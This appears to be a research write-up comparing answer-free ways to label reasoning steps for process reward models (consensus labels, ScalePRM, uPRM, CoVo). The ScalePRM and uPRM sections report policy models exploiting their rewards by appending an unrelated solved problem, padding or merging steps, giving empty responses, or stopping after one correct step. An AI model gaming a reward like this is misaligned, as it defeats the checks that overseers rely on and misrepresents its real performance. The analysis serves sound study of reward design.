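A direct test would change only the target answer. A developer could run it as follows:

1. Take problems with gold answers and set the answers aside.
2. Sample solutions to each problem and find the consensus answer.
3. Have one completer write 8 continuations from every prefix, and save their final answers.
4. Count how many continuations reach the gold answer and how many reach the consensus answer. This gives two sets of labels for the same steps.
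5. Train two copies of the same model, one on each set, with the same settings and the same order of examples.

The second set of labels takes almost no extra compute, because the compute-heavy continuations have already been generated. OmegaPRM's binary search would not work as well here because it uses the target answer to decide which prefix to continue from next, so the two PRMs would have different continuations.

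The two sets of labels differ only on problems where the vote is wrong, so any systematic difference between the PRMs must come from those problems. The developer should include enough of them to measure their effect, and repeat the training with several random seeds to see how much the results vary by chance.

A third PRM would help to explain any difference:

| PRM | Labels where the vote is right | Labels where the vote is wrong |
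|---|---|---|
| Gold | gold | gold |
| Consensus | gold (the same as consensus) | consensus |
| Omission | gold | problem left out |

The gap between the gold and omission PRMs would show what the developer loses by not having correct labels for those problems. The gap between the omission and consensus PRMs would show whether the wrong labels do further harm. If the consensus PRM did better than the omission PRM, the wrong votes would have provided some useful labels, perhaps for the steps before the mistake. Since leaving problems out shrinks the training set, the developer should give all three PRMs the same number of training updates.

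It would also be useful to train a PRM on the same number of wrong targets as the consensus PRM, but on randomly chosen problems. Each wrong target would be the most frequent wrong answer to its problem, as in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues. If this PRM did better than the consensus PRM, that would suggest that wrong votes are more harmful because they cluster on hard problems.

The test should include both soft and hard labels, because a wrong vote can reverse soft labels but tends only to make hard ones less informative. Zhang and colleagues tried hard-label thresholds from 1/8 to 7/8, using gold answers and 8 continuations, and recommend counting a step as correct if any continuation succeeds. That rule may not be the best for consensus labels.

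**The evaluation** should use new problems and report the results separately for right and wrong votes. Suppose the model that writes the test solutions has a correct majority answer on 700 of 1,000 problems, and best-of-N selection gives these results:

| Method | Correct where the vote is right (of 700) | Correct where the vote is wrong (of 300) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 700 | 0 | 70% |
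| Consensus PRM | 690 | 30 | 72% |
| Gold PRM | 650 | 90 | 74% |

The overall scores in the last column differ by only two points, but the gold PRM finds three times as many of the correct answers that the vote missed. It also overturns more correct votes.

The test set also has to be large enough. If exactly one of the two PRMs picks a correct solution on 10% of problems, the standard error of the gap in their accuracy is about 1.4 percentage points with 500 problems and 0.45 with 5,000. A two-point gap would be hard to distinguish from chance with 500 problems.

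On ProcessBench, the developer could have the model that produced the training votes also vote on each problem, then calculate separate F1 scores for problems where the majority answer is right and problems where it is wrong. For the second group, the developer could also record where the consensus PRM places the first error. If the PRM has learned mistakes that recur across the voting model's solutions, it should often accept those wrong steps.

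## How does voting on answers compare with other ways to label steps without answers?

Nobody appears to have compared consensus step labels directly with another kind of answer-free label. The closest alternatives are ScalePRM, uPRM and CoVo. ScalePRM takes a vote on whether each step is valid. uPRM uses a language model's probabilities for "correct" and "incorrect", and CoVo uses how strongly each prefix points to each final answer. ScalePRM has the best published results at finding wrong steps.

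### ScalePRM: a vote on every step

For *ScalePRM*, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote 8 solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then checked every solution 16 times without seeing the correct answer. Each check marked every step as correct or incorrect, with an explanation, and then gave a verdict on the whole solution. Each step's label was the majority of its 16 marks. *ScalePRM* then randomly picked a check that agreed with the majority on every step and trained the PRM to reproduce it.

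In the museum example, the verifier checks the faulty step itself, 9 − 3 = 6. If 11 of 16 checks find that the step leaves out the first day, it gets the label "incorrect", even if most solutions end in 36.

The team also tried voting only on the final verdict, having the verifier criticise and revise a single check, and showing the verifier the gold answer. For each kind of label, they trained two PRMs from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one that gives only marks and one that writes its reasons first. The table gives their F1 scores on ProcessBench.

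| How the labels were made | Marks only | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| One check, criticised and revised | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| 16 checks, vote on the final verdict | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| Vote on the final verdict, then revision | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| 16 checks, vote on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |
| Gold answer shown to the verifier | 66.4 | 63.2 |

Voting on each step gave the best score for both PRMs. Most of the gain came from using 16 checks, since voting on the final verdict alone scored less than one point lower.

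The verifier does not have to be larger than the model that wrote the solutions. With Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in both roles, the PRM scored 65.1 with step votes and 61.8 with one check. Voting added about as much with the smaller verifier (3.3 points) as with the larger one (3.6).

The team also marked 788 steps from 75 solutions without seeing the labels. The step votes matched the team's marks on 89% of the steps, and single checks matched on 76%. The paper doesn't give the share of correct steps, which makes these figures harder to interpret, because marking every step correct can also produce high agreement when errors are rare.

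### Does a known answer mislead the verifier?

Surprisingly, labels made with the gold answer gave a worse PRM than labels made without it. *ScalePRM* attributes this to anchoring, where a known answer biases the verifier towards judging steps by the outcome, so it accepts flawed steps when the final answer is right and rejects sound steps when the final answer is wrong.

This is plausible, but the experiments do not establish it. The gold-guided labels seem to come from one check per solution, so it is fairer to compare them with labels from one check made without the answer. Knowing the gold answer raised F1 by 2.5 points for one PRM and 3.4 for the other. Using 16 checks without the answer raised F1 more, but no run combined 16 checks with the gold answer. The team's own marking of 788 steps doesn't settle the question either, because they report no agreement figure for the gold-guided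 labels.

If anchoring explains why step votes beat gold-guided labels, their lead should be larger on Omni-MATH, where solutions with correct answers often contain flawed steps, than on GSM8K, where they rarely do. But with the marks-only PRM, step votes lead by 1.6 points on Omni-MATH and 1.8 on GSM8K. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the mislabelled steps would be in the training data, not in the benchmark.

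If anchoring is real, a developer should not show a verifier the consensus answer. When the consensus is wrong, the verifier would tend to accept the steps that lead to it and reject the steps of correct solutions.

Continuation labels also depend on an answer, but they don't simply copy the outcome of the solution they label. Suppose a solution makes the slip and then miscalculates 6 × 6 as 42. A verifier given 42 as the correct answer might accept the slip because the solution ends correctly. New continuations from the slip would still mostly end in 36, so its label would be 1/8 with 42 as the target.

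### ScalePRM in reinforcement learning

The team next used each PRM's final verdict on a solution as the reward for training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which they had first fine-tuned on solutions from a larger model. The table gives average accuracy on six math benchmarks.

| Reward | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 34.5 |
| Gold answers | 43.9 |
| PRM, marks only | 44.1 |
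| PRM, with reasons | 47.4 |

The PRM with reasons was worse at locating errors than the marks-only PRM but gave better rewards. A better ProcessBench score therefore doesn't guarantee a better reward.

The PRM's lead over gold answers does not isolate the effect of the label source, because a gold answer shows only whether the model's final answer is right, while the PRM learned from the written checks of a 32-billion-parameter model. Random rewards produced no improvement, so the gains are unlikely to come from training alone.

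The same setup also tested rewarding the model directly for agreeing with the majority answer among 16 solutions. At first this did about as well as gold rewards, but after 150 training steps the model collapsed into giving identical wrong answers. This is the only experiment in the paper that compares voting on answers with voting on steps. Step votes did better, but the PRM was fixed before training, while the answer vote changed with the model. A fixed PRM trained on consensus step labels would also have avoided that feedback loop.

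The model also found ways to exploit the PRMs:

- **Adding a solved problem.** After failing the actual problem, the model appended an unrelated one that it could solve. The PRMs gave full reward while accuracy fell almost to zero. The team stopped this by allowing only one answer and no text after it.
- **Adding steps.** One version of the reward gave 40% of its weight to the share of correct steps. A wrong solution with one bad step in 5 earns 0.32 from this part, and one with a single bad step in 40 earns 0.39. Between training steps 80 and 270, the model's solution to one problem grew from 19 steps to 39.
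- **Merging steps.** Another version divided each step's reward by the number of steps, so the model put its whole solution into one step.

A model that adds or merges steps can exploit the way a developer turns step scores into a reward. A PRM trained on consensus labels would probably be vulnerable to both exploits.

The step marks worked best when training used them selectively, reinforcing only the steps the PRM marked correct in successful solutions and discouraging only the steps it marked incorrect in failed ones. This method averaged 44.0% across three benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for training on the final verdict alone. Without a penalty on the number of steps, it also led the model to add more steps.

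### uPRM: reading probabilities instead of taking votes

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* introduces uPRM, which uses neither continuations nor written checks. A language model reads a solution with a "+" after each correct step and a "−" after the first wrong one. The program tries every possible position *j* for the first error and scores it by the probabilities that the model gives to the marks:

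$$S(j) = \log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j}\log p_t^+$$

Here $p_t^+$ and $p_t^-$ are the probabilities of "+" and "−" after step *t*, and they add up to 1. If the solution has no error, the score is the sum of $\log p_t^+$ over all its steps.

Suppose a museum solution restates the problem, makes the slip and then multiplies 6 × 6 = 36. If the model gives "+" probabilities of 0.95, 0.4 and 0.6 after the three steps, the candidates have these scores, shown as probabilities instead of logarithms:

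| First error | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Step 2 (the slip) | 0.95 × 0.6 | 0.57 |
| Step 3 | 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 | 0.15 |
| None | 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.6 | 0.23 |

The slip has the highest score. If the model had given it a "+" probability of 0.8, "no error" would have won with 0.46.

To make the scores more reliable, uPRM joins about 13 solutions into one text, so that the earlier solutions and their marks serve as examples when the model judges the next one. But this gives high scores to some useless patterns, such as marking the first step wrong in every solution or finding no errors at all. To discourage these patterns, uPRM adds a penalty when more than about three quarters of the batch falls into these two categories.

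The PRM is a modified copy of the same model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Reinforcement learning trains it to propose error positions with high joint scores, and an additional term keeps it from becoming certain too early. The training solutions came from PRM800K without their labels, though human supervision had also influenced the choice of those solutions. Once trained, the PRM scores each solution separately.

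The table compares uPRM's F1 scores on ProcessBench with two ways of using the same language model without further training. The last row comes from *ScalePRM*.

| | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, one solution at a time | 49.8 | 42.8 | 29.4 | 26.6 |
| uPRM | 58.3 | 52.6 | 42.7 | 39.8 |
| Same model prompted as a critic | 69.3 | 53.3 | 45.0 | 41.3 |

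uPRM clearly improves on the first row, which its team uses as the baseline. They attribute the gain to joint scoring, but the baseline also had no training, and no run trained a PRM on scores from one solution at a time. The same model did better still as a critic, probably because it could reason in writing before deciding. uPRM is cheaper to use because it reads the solution without writing anything.

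### uPRM for choosing solutions and supplying rewards

uPRM's results are better relative to other PRMs when the task is to choose a solution. With 8 solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, it averaged 60.1% on three benchmarks, while nine supervised PRMs scored between 60.0% and 60.8%. One of the nine, sPRM, had the same architecture and training solutions as uPRM but used the human labels, and scored 60.0%.

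However, the test does little to separate good PRMs from bad ones. Of the nine, the Math-Shepherd PRM and one trained on PRM800K both scored 60.4%, but *ScalePRM* lists their ProcessBench scores as 31.5 and 56.5. A perfect selector would have reached 69.1% on the test.

uPRM also beat majority voting, by up to 6.9 points with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and 4.4 with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. In these runs, uPRM guided a search over partial solutions. When it only chose among finished ones, its lead was smaller, about 4.1 and 2.9 points. The contest was also uneven, because a PRM with 14 billion parameters was competing with the votes of models about a tenth of its size. With larger models writing the solutions, majority voting was a strong baseline, and the guided search did worse.

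In reinforcement learning, uPRM did better than gold answers on average. The table gives mean accuracy on MATH-500, Minerva and OlympiadBench.

| Model in training | Gold answers | sPRM (human labels) | uPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2 | 45.8* | 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6 | collapsed early | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7 | collapsed early | 48.6* |

\* Measured at the last saved model before it began to exploit the reward.

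Both Qwen2.5-Math models completed training with uPRM and showed no sign of exploitation. With sPRM, the 7B version collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations and the 1.5B version after several hundred.

Qwen2.5-7B exploited both PRMs. With sPRM, it started giving empty or meaningless responses after about 30 iterations. With uPRM, after about 100 iterations, it learned to write one correct opening step and stop. One such step earned a reward of 0.98.

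To find out why, the team trained another PRM with ordinary supervised learning on uPRM's labels. Qwen2.5-7B no longer gave empty responses, but it learned to put its whole solution into one long step. This suggests that the kind of exploitation depends mainly on the labels, not on how the PRM learned them. The experiment covers only one language model, so it's too early to generalise.

Continuation labels might discourage a model from stopping after one step. uPRM scores only whether a step is valid, so a correct opening can get a score close to 1. A consensus step label also reflects how likely the completer is to finish with the target answer. For the opening step of the museum solution, that would be 0.575 when the slip has probability 0.4. Nobody has tested whether a PRM trained on these labels discourages early stopping in practice.

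### CoVo: voting without writing the continuations

CoVo is the closest relative of continuation voting. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, use it to reward language models in reinforcement learning without gold answers. The model writes several solutions, and the program collects their different final answers. At each prefix, it measures how readily the model would give each of those answers immediately:

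$$d(s,a) = -\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{j=1}^{|a|}\log \pi(a_j \mid s, a_{<j})$$

Here *s* is the prefix, *a* is an answer made of |*a*| tokens, and $\pi$ is the model's probability for the next token. A small distance means the model already favors that answer. CoVo measures only this current preference, whereas continuations would show which answer the model reaches after more reasoning. When a long calculation has barely started, the current preference may be a poor guide to its result.

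A solution's consistency is the share of its prefixes that are closer to its own answer than to any rival answer. Its volatility is the position of the last prefix that is closer to a rival, divided by the number of steps.

Suppose a museum solution has four steps and counts the days in the second. CoVo is applied to the problem alone and to the prefixes after steps 1, 2 and 3, and suppose each reading favours the answer that most continuations would reach. If the probability of miscounting the days is 0.4, the readings before the count favour 42, the correct answer. A solution with the correct count then has a consistency of 1 and a volatility of 0. A solution with the miscount favours 42 twice and then 36 twice, so its consistency is 0.5 and its volatility is 0.25. If the probability of miscounting is 0.7, the early readings favour 36 and the two solutions swap scores. A mistake that most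 solutions share therefore leads CoVo to favour wrong solutions, just as it leads the vote to the wrong answer.

CoVo averages these numbers over all solutions with the same answer and gives those solutions the same reward. In the simplest version, the reward is the average of consistency minus volatility. The final version treats each solution as a vector whose length is its consistency and whose angle, in radians, is its volatility. It adds the vectors and divides the length of the sum by the number of solutions.

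The final version of this reward mostly measures consistency. Zhang and colleagues claim that it still falls as volatility rises, but if every solution in a group has the same volatility, changing it only rotates the arrows together and leaves the reward unchanged. When volatilities differ, they can reduce the reward by at most about 12%.

Correct and incorrect solutions differed greatly on these measures. On MMLU, a set of general-knowledge questions, consistency averaged 0.82 for correct solutions and 0.24 for incorrect ones. But many incorrect solutions end in rare answers, which a majority vote would also reject. The paper doesn't report consistency separately for solutions that reach a popular wrong answer, the case where a replacement for voting would be most useful.

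The training results are close to those of majority-vote rewards. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge. The gold-answer runs use the same reinforcement learning algorithm as CoVo.

| Model | Before training | Majority vote (TTRL) | CoVo | Gold answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 41.8 | 45.3 | 45.6 | 45.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 51.8 | 54.4 | 55.0 | 54.4 |
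| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.1 | 63.5 | 64.0 | 64.0 |

CoVo's lead over TTRL is at most 0.6 points. With both Qwen models, more than half of the lead comes from AMC, where one problem is worth 2.5 points.

A stronger argument for CoVo is that its rewards stayed accurate during training, while majority-vote rewards became less reliable. However, CoVo needs different answers to compare. If every solution gives the same wrong answer, consistency is 1 for all of them. To delay this, CoVo adds a bonus for less predictable reasoning.

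CoVo does not produce step labels, but a developer could adapt its measurements to do so. For each prefix, the developer would divide the model's probability for the consensus answer by the sum of its probabilities for all the sampled answers. This would give an approximate consensus label for the step without having the model generate any continuations.

### Costs and shared mistakes

The table compares the four methods for a solution with 8 steps. For CoVo, it assumes that the sampled solutions contain four different answers.

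| Method | What it votes on or reads | Work per solution | Needs a short final answer? | Shared mistake that defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus step labels | final answers of solutions and continuations | 56 continuations | yes | most solutions reach the same wrong answer |
| ScalePRM | written verdicts on each step | 16 written checks | no | most checks accept the same wrong step |
| uPRM | probabilities of "+" and "−" | repeated readings during training | no | the model gives "+" a high probability after a wrong step |
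| CoVo | probabilities of final answers | 32 short readings | yes | early prefixes already favour the wrong answer |

The 56 continuations contain about as much text as 28 full solutions. If each of ScalePRM's checks is as long as the solution, 16 checks with a verifier of the same size take roughly half as much compute as the continuations. uPRM needed 5.5 hours on 8 GPUs in total, compared with 4.25 hours for training sPRM on existing labels. CoVo's readings cover only the few tokens of each answer, so they should take much less compute than continuations.

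ScalePRM and uPRM could in principle label proofs and other work that has no short final answer. Both papers tested only mathematics problems with definite answers, so this advantage is untested.

Taking more votes from the same verifier has the same limit as taking more votes on answers. If the verifier misses an error in most of its checks, adding checks makes the wrong label more likely. Yang and colleagues warn more generally that rewards become more exposed to correlated errors and exploitation as they depend less on independent evidence.

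Checking a step is a different task from solving the problem. A model could make the same mistake in 70% of its solutions and still notice it in 60% of its checks, so the consensus answer would be wrong but most of the votes on that step would be right. A wrong consensus answer also affects every solution to the problem, whereas a wrong step vote affects one step, although the verifier may accept the same mistake wherever it appears.

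The published results for the ScalePRM run with one model in both roles don't show how accurate the model's step votes were on problems where its own majority answer was wrong. That run would be useful for studying this.

### Which comparisons were fair?

The best-controlled comparison in these papers is between ScalePRM's two kinds of vote, because both used 16 checks of the same solutions. Its comparison of voting with a single check also kept the models and solutions the same, but voting used 16 times as many checks. uPRM and sPRM shared their architecture and training solutions but differed in both labels and training method, which is why the extra PRM trained on uPRM's labels was useful. CoVo and TTRL started from the same language models, but both rewarded whole solutions rather than individual steps.

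Comparisons across papers are less reliable. Averaged over the four parts of ProcessBench, uPRM scores 48.4, compared with 65.1 for the version of ScalePRM that used only Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Both PRMs started from that model, so the gap of almost 17 points is probably not due to chance alone. Written checks are one likely reason, but the PRMs also differed in their training solutions and output formats.

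*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* provides the closest substitute for a test of consensus step labels. It found that a PRM trained on an LLM judge's verdicts located errors better than one trained on labels from continuations checked against gold answers. Using consensus answers instead of gold answers would probably not close that gap. A PRM trained on consensus labels might still choose solutions as well as the judge-trained PRM, because the two PRMs in the comparison performed almost equally well in best-of-8 selection.
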